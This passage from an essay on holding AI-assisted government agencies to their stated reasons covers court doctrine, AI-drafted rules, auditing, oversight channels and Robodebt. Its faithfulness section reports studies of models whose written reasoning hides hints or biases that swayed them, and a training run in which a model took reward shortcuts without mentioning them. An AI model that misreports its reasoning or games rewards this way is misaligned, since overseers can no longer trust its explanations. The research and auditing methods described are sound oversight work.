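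### How courts hold agencies to their grounds

US courts have long refused to let an agency replace a bad reason with a better one after someone sues. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which had to approve the reorganisation, would not let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company on the same terms as other holders. The commission believed that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required it to refuse, but the Supreme Court found that they did not. The commission argued that its experience with reorganisations supported the order anyway. The Court judged the order only on the grounds the commission had given when issuing it, and sent the case back.

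Courts therefore judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, and a legislature reading those reasons knows that the agency cannot change them in court. The stated reasons may still not be the real ones. The commission reconsidered the Chenery case, reached the same result based on its own experience and the statute, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. An agency set on a result can keep trying reasons until a court accepts one, and with AI it can draft each new one in minutes.

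Judges usually accept a stated reason if the record supports it. They seldom let anyone question officials about their thinking unless there are strong signs of bad faith. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the best-known exception. In March 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had been interested in the question since soon after he took office in early 2017. His staff had looked for another department to request it, and the Justice Department did so only after Ross contacted the attorney general.

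The Court found, by five votes to four, that the stated reason appeared contrived, and it returned the decision to the department. The government dropped the question that July. Ross lost even though the Court also found that the evidence before him could have justified asking the question. The Court objected because the only reason he gave did not match the record of how he had decided. It did not require officials to disclose every motive.

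The judges could see the mismatch because officials had written to one another while making the decision. If an AI system decides and explains in one step, it leaves no such record unless the agency keeps its instructions to the system, the files the system read, the drafts and the model version.

### AI-drafted rules in the United States

Federal agencies have begun to use AI on regulations, and both court decisions apply to the result. Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* describes a 2025 proposal by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. It also cites reports that senior officials at the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules "in a matter of minutes or even seconds".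 DOGE built the SweetREX Regulation AI Plan Builder, which MeriTalk describes as a generative AI tool to help agencies identify, review and remove regulations. The tool now belongs to the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office.

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to explain its rules. Ascher and Lewis argue that the agency must also explain the tools it uses to make those rules, as it already must with mathematical models. An agency that relies on a language model would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it trusts the result.

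Outsiders have had trouble finding out even whether an agency used AI. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes one approach, asking during the public comment period. His organisation, Governing for Impact, asked the Office of Personnel Management whether it had used AI for a proposed rule on civil servants and, if so, which product and prompts it had used, what the product had produced and what staff had done with the output. Ascher concedes that the law may not require agencies to disclose every use, but he thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to such a comment.

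The prompts may be the most revealing item on his list. If an official asked a model to weigh the evidence on a rule, its answer could have influenced the decision, but if the official asked it to justify repealing the rule, the decision came first. An administration may lawfully choose a policy and then ask its staff to write the case for it. But someone who wants to change that policy needs to know that the choice was political, because rebutting the technical argument would not change it.

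In October 2025, Government Executive (2025) reported that the legal nonprofit Democracy Forward had sued under public-records law to make four agencies, including the Office of Management and Budget, release documents on their use of AI in dismantling regulations. In September 2026, two groups appealed against the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to release its impact assessments for high-impact AI tools, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026). That dispute is about the agency's AI tools generally, not just their use in drafting rules.

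A harder legal question is whether officials can adopt reasons they did not come up with themselves. Officials have long signed documents their staff wrote. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning the agriculture secretary about how he had studied a long record and consulted his subordinates, and compared him to a judge, who could not be questioned that way. On that view, an official who reads an AI-written justification and agrees with it makes it the agency's own.

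Ascher and Lewis reply that the Act requires agencies to consider the relevant material before they decide, and that someone who merely approves a model's output has not considered it. A federal appeals court has suggested that officials may breach this duty by relying on badly skewed staff summaries of public comments. The DOGE proposal allowed 12 minutes of human review for each AI-generated proposal for deregulation and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. Ascher and Lewis think an agency working this way risks having a court find its reasons contrived, as in the census case.

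They acknowledge that agencies may never work this way. DOGE's former general counsel has written that human lawyers and policy experts still have substantial work to do after using AI, and the Environmental Protection Agency says people will supervise the AI that sorts its comments. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much review is enough. A sensible test is whether the official had the time, information and authority to reject the draft, and would have rejected it if its reasons had been unsound. If so, those reasons helped produce the decision, whoever wrote them.

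That test covers one rule at a time. If a model also picks 50 regulations out of several thousand to propose for repeal, an official might find a good reason for each repeal and still be unable to explain why the agency chose those 50. A pattern in the selection, such as a tendency to pick rules that protect workers, would not appear in any of the 50 justifications.

Agencies have continued to use AI in rulemaking while lawyers argue about it. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group critical of the practice, takes what it calls a harm-reduction approach because it expects future administrations to use AI too. In July, Newhouse (2026) reported growing concern in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. In August, SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) relayed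 warnings from former federal officials that courts might overturn rules made with AI.

### How faithful models' written reasoning is

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text would be useful to an auditor if it recorded how the model decided. Researchers test whether it does by changing something in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions what they changed.

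Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. For example, one hint reported a Stanford professor's opinion, and another claimed that the model had picked that answer itself in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and larger models were not reliably better. Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4 per cent of cases when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5 per cent when it was their own supposed earlier answer. The overall rate was 82.6 per cent under a second method of classifying the same cases, so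 the figure depends partly on what counts as an acknowledgement.

Young's rougher keyword count matters more for an agency that sends letters. Models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. One model mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. An agency that kept only the letter would lose most of what the model disclosed.

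These tests may be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to think of a good argument for that answer, and the model might then choose the answer because of the argument. An auditor would still want to know about the opinion, because it would continue to influence the model after someone had corrected the argument.

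Tests on hiring, loans and university admissions come closer to what an agency does. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) made pairs of applications that differed in one respect and looked for factors that changed a model's decisions but did not appear among its stated reasons. In one test, they added a sentence about religion to 2,500 loan applications without changing the finances. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair, the model treated the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in the application it rejected, but treated the same ratio as outweighed by other strengths in the one it approved.

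The hidden effects in hiring were also small, about 3 to 5 points, and many models favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black Americans. The models often stated what influenced them. Of the combinations of model and factor that Arcuschin and colleagues did not flag, they excluded 83 per cent because the model had cited the factor.

The two readings of the debt ratio suggest that a model can give much the same reasoning for opposite conclusions. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) measured this in 71 cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning in those pairs was 96 per cent as similar as in pairs where the answers agreed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer.

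Explanations are still worth having. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Other models acted as observers, predicting the second decision with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

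(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An observer whose accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent makes a quarter fewer errors, which gives a score of 0.25. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.365. Models' explanations of their own decisions also helped observers more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

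But depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it was avoiding active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Even an excellent accuracy record doesn't prove that an agency's letters are faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) found no consistently clear link between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct. In the same experiments, final answers showed more unfaithfulness when the model was less certain of them, so an auditor with limited time might start with the borderline cases.

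Training can make reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking, even though signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

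This was one small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The measurements don't establish that the model was trying to hide anything. But they give an agency another reason not to punish a system for embarrassing explanations, besides the risk that the system will conform to whatever its evaluators approve of.

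### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor can adapt these methods to an agency's system if they have a frozen copy of it and permission to run altered files through it. The results for the 400 rural claimants whose letters cite a missing certificate might look like this.

| What the auditor does to the 400 refused files | Files the system now pays |
|---|---|
| Runs them again unchanged | 8 |
| Adds a tenancy certificate | 120 |
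| Changes the rural address to an urban one, still without a certificate | 290 |
| Makes both changes | 355 |

The unchanged run measures how much the system varies by chance. The auditor started with refusals, so any random change can only be towards payment. Without the unchanged run, an auditor might wrongly attribute those 8 payments to the certificate.

Adding the certificate tests the cited factor. *Position* (2026) describes a general version of this test, in which the tester changes the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the missing certificate had decided these claims, nearly all 400 should now succeed, but only 120 do. Before concluding that the letters are unfaithful, the auditor has to rule out a second valid ground for denial. A claimant with no certificate and too high an income would still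 fail after the certificate was added, and the letter would be true but incomplete.

This check can also produce a false pass. Suppose the system demanded certificates only from rural claimants. Adding a certificate would then reverse every refusal, so the letters would look faithful even though the agency was applying a different rule from the one it stated.

The auditor can catch that by changing a factor the letters don't mention. When the auditor makes the address urban and still leaves out the certificate, 290 of the 400 claims succeed, so the address matters more than the document. The mandate determines whether the address is allowed to matter. This check works only if somebody thinks to test the address. Arcuschin and colleagues partly automated this step by having a model read a few dozen applications and suggest factors to test. They used a stricter statistical standard to allow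 for the number of guesses. But a tester may still overlook a combination of factors, or change the address and leave a rural phone number in the file. Detecting small effects also requires many files. An effect of 3.7 percentage points would change only about 15 decisions in 400, which an auditor could easily mistake for chance.

For the third check, the auditor uses the rule stated in the letters to predict decisions on new cases. Suppose the auditor picks 200 new claims, half rural and half urban, all without certificates and otherwise similar. The stated rule predicts that all 200 will be refused. If the system refuses 90 of the rural claims and 25 of the urban ones, the stated rule is right 115 times, while a rival rule, "refuse if rural", is right 165 times (90 refusals and 75 payments).

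Predicting decisions from the stated reason tests that reason as a claimant or legislator would use it, and requires no altered files. But a rule can predict well without being the cause. If the auditor had not selected which claims to test, and nearly all the rural claimants had lacked certificates while nearly all the urban ones had them, the two rules would have made almost the same predictions. The check also reveals little about rare cases. An auditor should fail any reason too vague to predict anything. If the reasons are meant for the public, people should make some of the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human and AI judges for this purpose.

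In the example, 45 files stay refused even with both changes, so the letters and the auditor's theory don't explain every refusal, even together. A legislature could still act on the result, because fixing how addresses are handled would help about 290 of these claimants, compared with 120 for the reform that the letters suggested.

An auditor can use similar checks on AI-drafted rules. If a model recommends repealing a safety rule on the grounds that the rule costs more than it saves, the auditor can reverse the figures in the cost study and run the model again. If the model still recommends repeal, the study probably did not produce the recommendation. Testing the model cannot show why an official approved the recommendation, or why someone chose that model or its instructions. To answer those questions, an investigator needs dated records like the ones that exposed the census decision.

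The agency should not choose the files for any of these checks or see them beforehand, because a supplier could tune the system to pass. The agency also has to keep a working copy of every version that has decided claims. If the supplier replaces the model in March and the auditor arrives in June, rerunning January's refusals on the new model would test the old model's reasons against the new model's behavior.

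## Getting reasons to people who will notice a problem

A faithful reason helps correct drift only if somebody reads it, recognises a problem and has cause to speak up. A benefits agency that refuses 10,000 claims a month sends out 10,000 reasons, but each claimant sees only their own, and the legislators who wrote the agency's mandate may not see any.

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes three ways for a legislator to learn what an agency is doing. She can look for herself, but this takes time and loses much of the benefit of delegating. She can ask the agency, which knows most but may be reluctant to tell her. Or she can listen to an informed outsider, who may mislead her to serve his own interests. Because a required reason is the agency's own report, she still needs inspectors or outsiders to test it.

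### Inspections and complaints

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two forms of congressional oversight, which they called "police patrols" and "fire alarms". The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) quotes their definitions. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations of Congress's goals. Annual budget hearings are an example. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of departing from Congress's goals and seek a remedy.

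The manual's example of a fire alarm is from 2014, when news media reported long waits at some Veterans Health Administration facilities and the deaths of veterans waiting for care. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs also reported on the problem, and Congress investigated and passed legislation, but only after people had died.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on complaints ("fire alarms") is usually more efficient for Congress than carrying out inspections ("police patrols"), because other people spend the time and money to watch agencies. Required reasons have to be usable in different ways under the two methods. An inspector needs the agency to record reasons in the same form for every case and to let the inspector choose which files to read. A person who might complain needs to receive the reason, know where to complain, and understand the reason well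 enough to see what is wrong, which she can't do if it says only "insufficient evidence."

A specific reason also makes a claimant's complaint easier to check. Cameron and Gordon (2021) conclude in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that voters may disregard a challenger's warning about an elected official as fake unless they can verify it with almost no effort. Legislators deciding which complaints to pursue face a similar problem. A claimant who says only that the agency is unfair is asking a legislator to trust her. If she encloses the letter refusing her for lack of a tenancy certificate, along with the agency's receipt for that certificate, the legislator can see the mistake in a minute.

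### Harm that nobody reports

Complaints come from people who have lost something and know it. Cameron and Gordon give the example of students, who complain when a teaching assistant marks them too low but not when he marks them too high. An agency that drifts towards paying people who don't qualify will get no complaints from them. If it then adjusts its system to reduce complaints, it will tend to make fewer wrongful refusals and more wrongful payments, whatever ratio its mandate sets between the two.

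Complaints also miss harm that is spread thinly. Suppose an update underpays two million people by $3 a month. Together they lose $72 million a year, but each loses only $36, which may not be worth an afternoon of appealing, and each would gain if somebody else complained. By contrast, a trade association that stood to lose a tenth of the total would probably have staff to notice the change and lawyers to contest it.

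Other people can't tell that anything has gone wrong. A taxpayer knows that the tax office has audited her, but not whether it audits people of her ethnic group more often than others. Someone who never heard of a benefit because the agency's software didn't select him for a letter has no decision to appeal. Better reasons in individual letters won't help either of them, because every letter could be accurate and somebody would still have to compare groups to find the problem.

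Too many complaints can be as unhelpful as too few. Cameron and Gordon describe research on US appeals courts, where a judge can dissent to alert the Supreme Court that her colleagues have departed from its doctrine. If her views are extreme, she may dissent so often that the Supreme Court stops paying attention. AI could create the same problem for agencies, since software can easily draft an objection to every decision. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* that powerful companies already flood agencies with comments supporting their position on proposed rules. For decisions about individuals, they propose that agencies pool most appeals and evaluate them together. If fifty people complained about errors from the same faulty database, one reviewer would then see the pattern, which could look like unrelated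 mistakes if each complaint went to a different reviewer.

### How many files an inspector has to read

An inspector doesn't have to wait for a complaint, but she does have to draw an affected file and recognise it. If a share p of files is affected, the chance that a random sample of n files contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one, that figure must be no more than 0.05, so

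n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If reviewers recognise only some of the affected files, p is the share of all files that are both affected and recognisable. For example, if 1 per cent of files are affected and reviewers recognise 30 per cent of those, p is 0.003.

| Share of files affected | Files to read if reviewers recognise every affected file | Files to read if they recognise 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
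| 1 per cent | 299 | 998 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 9,985 |

A random sample of 299 files works about as well for an agency with ten million files as for one with 100,000, so inspecting for common faults is practical even at large agencies. But a single affected file may look like an isolated slip. To have the same chance of drawing five affected files as a sample of 299 gives of drawing one, an inspector has to read more than 900, even if she recognises every affected file. Reviewers also flag some sound files by mistake. If they do this with 2 per cent of sound files, a sample of 998 will produce about 20 mistaken flags alongside three correct ones.

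The figures for 30 per cent recognition assume that each affected file has an independent chance of being recognised. But reviewers with the same training may all miss the same problem. If none of them knows that a database has poor records of rural addresses, they may pass every file affected, and reading more files won't help.

Cohen and colleagues propose that human experts decide a share of cases again without seeing the AI system's recommendation, concentrating on the kinds where errors are more likely, such as benefit claims from people with cognitive disabilities. Each reviewer reaches her own decision, and someone else looks into the cases where it differs from the system's. The reviewer therefore doesn't need to find the flaw in a plausible letter.

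### Why totals can show a shift sooner

Counting the reasons in every file means that finding a fault doesn't depend on which files are sampled. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 refusals a month, and about 1,000 of them are normally for missing documents. A fault then moves another 100 refusals, 1 per cent of the total, into that category. The rise to 1,100 would stand out in the first month, because chance typically shifts the monthly figure by only about 30.

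An inspector who read 299 of those refusals would expect 33 to cite missing documents, compared with 30 before the fault. She couldn't distinguish that difference from chance. Her sample would probably include at least one affected file, but it would look much like the others in its category.

The total does not explain the rise, but it narrows the search. About one in eleven of the 1,100 refusals is affected, so the inspector needs to read only 32 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding an affected file, compared with 299 from the whole pile.

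This works less well for rare faults. A fault that affected 0.1 per cent of refusals would add only ten to the monthly figure. The shift would reach three times the typical variation due to chance only after about 810,000 refusals, or nearly seven years. Real totals also move with the seasons and the economy, so an auditor has to allow a wider margin than chance alone requires. Some drift leaves the stated grounds unchanged, as when refusals moved to rural areas in the earlier example. To catch that kind, Cohen and colleagues would require monthly figures on approvals, tax audits and similar decisions, broken down by demographic and other categories.

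Totals are therefore most useful for detecting small harms to many people, which produce few complaints, while complaints are most useful for detecting rare and severe harms, which barely affect the totals. An institution that offers only one of these channels will predictably miss one kind of harm, and a supplier or official who understands this could exploit it.

### Audits and village meetings in Indonesia

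*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared inspection with monitoring by the people affected, in a randomised experiment on 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with public money, in a project typically costing around $8,800. Olken told a random selection of villages that the government's audit agency would certainly examine their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 per cent. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

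Olken measured how much money went missing independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had been paid. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears during honest construction. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. On average, about 24 per cent of the spending was missing.

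The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Olken's team measured the roads before the final audits, so most villages had changed their behaviour because they expected an inspection. In an AI-run institution, the prospect of an audit has to deter the officials and suppliers who choose a system's settings.

About a fifth of spending was still missing in the audited villages. The auditors found at least one problem in 90 per cent of them, but most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept their expenditure ledger properly, and 38 per cent had not followed the rules for buying materials. Such findings rarely prove theft, but villages with better administrative scores tended to have less money missing. An auditor who checks whether every refusal letter contains a reason could similarly report hundreds of defects without learning whether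 the agency has drifted.

The audits may also have led officials to replace one form of corruption with another. The auditors examined accounts and construction but not hiring. Relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, which Olken considers suggestive evidence of such a shift. An agency that knows which totals its auditors watch might likewise let problems build up in the others.

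To encourage villagers to monitor the spending, Olken sent out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In some villages, people also received anonymous comment forms. Invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent, and villagers returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting, but neither measure detectably reduced missing spending overall. Invitations raised the share of meetings that discussed a possible corruption problem by less than three percentage points.

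Two results differed from the average. Invitations substantially reduced missing wages but did not reduce missing materials, and materials made up most of the budget. Olken argues that workers had a strong reason to check their own pay, whereas a thinner layer of gravel harmed everyone only a little. The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out. When village officials could influence who received the forms, they could steer the forms to their supporters.

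In *Monitoring Corruption*, a later paper that builds on the same experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) take a more favourable view of villagers. They find that participation had a large effect on missing spending, but only where there was no audit. They argue that credible inspection from above can discourage people from watching for themselves. If so, an agency that advertises its audits may receive fewer complaints without having fewer faults, so a legislature shouldn't treat a drop in complaints after a new audit scheme as good news on its own.

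### When published findings change votes

The auditors in Indonesia reported to the same meetings that could embarrass the officials, but in Brazil auditors' findings had to reach a whole electorate. From 2003, Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent teams of about 10 to 15 auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. It published summaries of the findings online and gave them to the media. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in 2004. The government audited some before the election and others afterwards, so voters in the second group voted without the findings.

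On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's results, but the effect varied with the number of violations found. Where auditors found two violations associated with corruption, publishing the findings before the vote reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points. Where they found three, it fell by almost fourteen points. Ferraz and Finan infer that voters already expected some corruption and punished mayors only for more than they had assumed.

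Local radio strengthened the effect. Where auditors found two violations and there was one local station, the chance of re-election fell by eleven percentage points. Where there was local radio and auditors found no corruption, it rose by seventeen. The lottery did not assign radio stations, so places with and without them could differ in other ways, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for education, population, political competition and other factors.

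Later evidence is less encouraging. Dunning and colleagues (2019) coordinated seven randomised trials, planned for six countries, in which independent teams gave voters nonpartisan information about politicians' performance before elections. They registered in advance how they would combine the results. Overall, they found no evidence that typical campaigns of this kind changed how people voted. Because they had committed to publishing a joint analysis, this result is less likely to reflect selective reporting of successful trials than the results of separately published studies.

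These studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause of success, but in the more successful cases, the information gave someone a new reason to act. Indonesian workers learned that officials had claimed wages nobody received. Some Brazilian voters learned that their mayor was worse than they had thought, and opposition candidates used the reports in their campaigns. A leaflet gives a voter no such reason if it confirms what she already believes or covers something she cares little about.

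It also seems to matter whether the reader can expect others to act. One voter can't remove a mayor, and one claimant can't usually change an algorithm. A radio broadcast tells listeners about the problem and, unlike private information, also lets them know that their neighbours have heard about it. Ferraz and Finan did not test this separately, but it would help explain the difference between broadcast audits and campaigns that reach voters one at a time.

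The threat of consequences also mattered in Indonesia, where the audits had the most effect in villages whose head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending in those villages fell to about 6 per cent. If an AI-run agency published its reasons on a website nobody visits, with no one's job or contract at stake, it would resemble the cases that failed more than those that succeeded.

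### Giving each reader a usable reason

People affected by a decision need the reasons for it in their own case, in terms they can compare with what they know. Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* recommends that British authorities tell people, in the same message as the decision, that an automated tool contributed to it and how. People shouldn't have to request this information, because many don't know it exists. The organisation has catalogued more than fifty automated systems in British government, and says that researchers uncovered most known uses of AI through laborious work such as freedom-of-information requests.

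The letter should also include the code the agency uses to count the refusal. An adviser who sees twenty letters with the same code can then check whether the national total for that code has risen. For people who can't manage a written complaint, Cohen and colleagues propose trained staff who explain the process and can flag troubling cases to the team that corrects the system. These staff couldn't change decisions, but they would restore some of the informal warnings that caseworkers used to pass on.

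Auditors need regular totals for every code, broken down by group and system version, and the right to pull the files behind any figure. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* and found that compliance units mostly became involved in response to specific events, such as a new project or feature. Oversight did not generally continue after approval. Six interviews can't show how common this is, but where it happens, drift between approvals would go unnoticed. A monthly table prompts auditors to check even when nobody has announced a change.

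Schmitz and colleagues also recommend designing monitoring tools for either technical teams or subject experts, since agencies often keep the two apart. A statistician can see that refusals for missing documents have risen by 10%, but it may take an experienced caseworker to check thirty of the files and find the documents in them.

Legislators have the least time per decision. Cohen and colleagues describe US congressional committees as short of resources, with many generalists on their staff. A committee therefore needs a summary of the system-level justification, a few pages long, covering goals, trade-offs and the groups that lose most. It should also compare last year's predictions with the results and list the grounds for refusal that have changed most. If the summary keeps the same format each year and arrives before the budget hearing, members can ask about changes while the agency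 is asking them for money. An auditor should choose which changes to list, because an agency could hide an awkward change among several harmless ones.

Researchers and journalists need computer-searchable records because they look for patterns nobody has asked about. Cohen and colleagues propose publishing overall performance figures and giving outside researchers conditional access to more detailed data, perhaps under rules like those for census records. Removing names isn't enough to protect privacy, because a claimant's age and disability may identify her in a small village. For journalists, the Brazilian results suggest publishing figures by district where the numbers are large enough to protect privacy. A local station has more use for its own town's refusal rate than for a national average.

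### When AI reads the reasons

Few of these readers will work through thousands of reasons unaided. A committee's staff will probably ask a language model to summarise them, which adds another agent to the chain between the institution and its principal. The model can read all 10,000 refusals instead of a sample, but it may still fail to recognise what matters. It may also miss the same things every time, particularly if it shares a supplier or training data with the system it is reviewing. A fluent summary that omits the rural refusals would make the committee more confident without telling it about the problem.

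Staff can test a summariser by planting files with known faults among the real ones and checking how many it reports. If it finds 14 of 20 planted cases with a missing certificate but none of 20 with a misread address, they know that a human still needs to look for misread addresses. They should compute totals with ordinary counting software, not take them from the model's prose. The model should also cite the files behind each statement so that someone can check a few. As with an auditor's other tests, neither the agency nor the supplier should choose the planted files or see them beforehand.

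## Changing the institution's course once a problem is noticed

A faulty system can keep running long after people notice the fault. In late 2016, Australians began to complain publicly about false debts from Robodebt, a government scheme to recover overpaid benefits, and the scheme ran for almost three more years. Families and assessors objected about as quickly after November 2025, when Australia's aged-care tool began to set funding levels that no assessor could override. A year later, the government had promised a limited way to bypass the tool but had not yet introduced it.

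Both systems applied fixed rules that people had written, so anyone who had the rules could have worked out a result by hand. The two cases show how slowly a government may act even when somebody can explain the fault in a paragraph, but they reveal little about how to diagnose an opaque learning model.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia reduces unemployment benefits based on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly figures from employers. From July 2015, the Department of Human Services compared those figures with the earnings people had declared while on benefits. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or bank statements, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered, often a whole year. It then recalculated the benefit as though the person had earned that average every fortnight.

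The seasonal worker described earlier earns $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. Under a simplified version of the real rules, her benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100. In the 13 fortnights without work, she correctly declared no income and received the full $500. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives her an income of $1,000 in each, which would have cut her benefit by $450. The department therefore demands 13 × $450, or $5,850, from someone who owes nothing. The same calculation would be right for someone who earned a steady wage all year.

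Officials had used averaging before, but usually after trying to get records from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to get the records themselves, and some had to find payslips several years old. From September 2016 the department also automated most of the process. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year, but by the end of 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

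The first letter asked people to check their income details online but did not explain that the department would average their earnings if they failed to reply. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in 2017 that the letter also left out the helpline number. *Robodebt* (2022) reproduces a debtor's evidence to a Senate committee. The debtor asked "How do you fight that?" after describing how staff had insisted by phone that the debtor's circumstances had changed, when they had not.

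Ministers argued that people should receive only the benefits they were entitled to, and that anyone who disagreed with a figure could correct it. When a payslip cleared up a mismatch, they counted this as the process working, not as an error. Some check was needed, because overpayments do happen and the old manual checks reached few of them. But the department treated a mismatch as proof of overpayment, when it only showed that someone should look further.

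### Correct reasons that fixed one debt at a time

In a decision of 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, explained the legal flaw. A debt exists only if someone received more than their entitlement, and the entitlement depends on income in each fortnight. A yearly average does not show what a casual worker earned in any one fortnight. Since the department was claiming the debt, it had to find the evidence and could not rely on the recipient's failure to disprove the debt. Carney decided five cases this way in 2017, and other tribunal members reached the same conclusion.

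His reasons were specific, applied to every debt that rested on averaging alone, and went directly to the department, but they changed nothing beyond the cases he decided. The tribunal heard first-stage benefit appeals in private and did not publish the decisions, so other debtors, journalists and legislators could not read them. The decisions also did not bind the department in later cases. If the department had appealed, the tribunal's second stage would normally have published its reasons, but the department accepted its losses and kept averaging other people's incomes.

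Whatever officials intended, the government had a financial reason to take this course. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, approving a class-action settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. That is roughly $4,000 each, so losing 500 appeals would have cost the government about $2 million. A single published ruling against averaging would have threatened the whole amount. An institution in that position does best financially by satisfying the people who complain and leaving the rule alone.

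Other forums did not correct the problem. The Ombudsman's 2017 report led to clearer letters but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that officials had misled his office. A Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the scheme, but the government continued it. The Royal Commission's report also describes two legal warnings to officials. Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful. An outside firm reached a similar view in August 2018, but officials left its opinion in draft.

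Two test cases in the Federal Court finally forced a decision. Victoria Legal Aid brought the first in February 2019 for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, but the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The second, for Deanna Amato, was harder to end this way because the government had already taken her tax refund. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, concluded that averaging alone could not support a debt. The government stopped raising such debts on 19 November, and eight days later the court declared Amato's debt invalid with the government's consent.

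Stated reasons helped end averaging. The Solicitor-General's argument was essentially Carney's. After leaving the tribunal, Carney had published it in a law journal, where campaigners and lawyers could use it. But averaging ended 32 months after his first decision and about eight weeks after the Solicitor-General's opinion. By then the argument came from someone ministers could hardly dismiss, and a judge was about to rule on it.

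### The aged-care tool from November 2025

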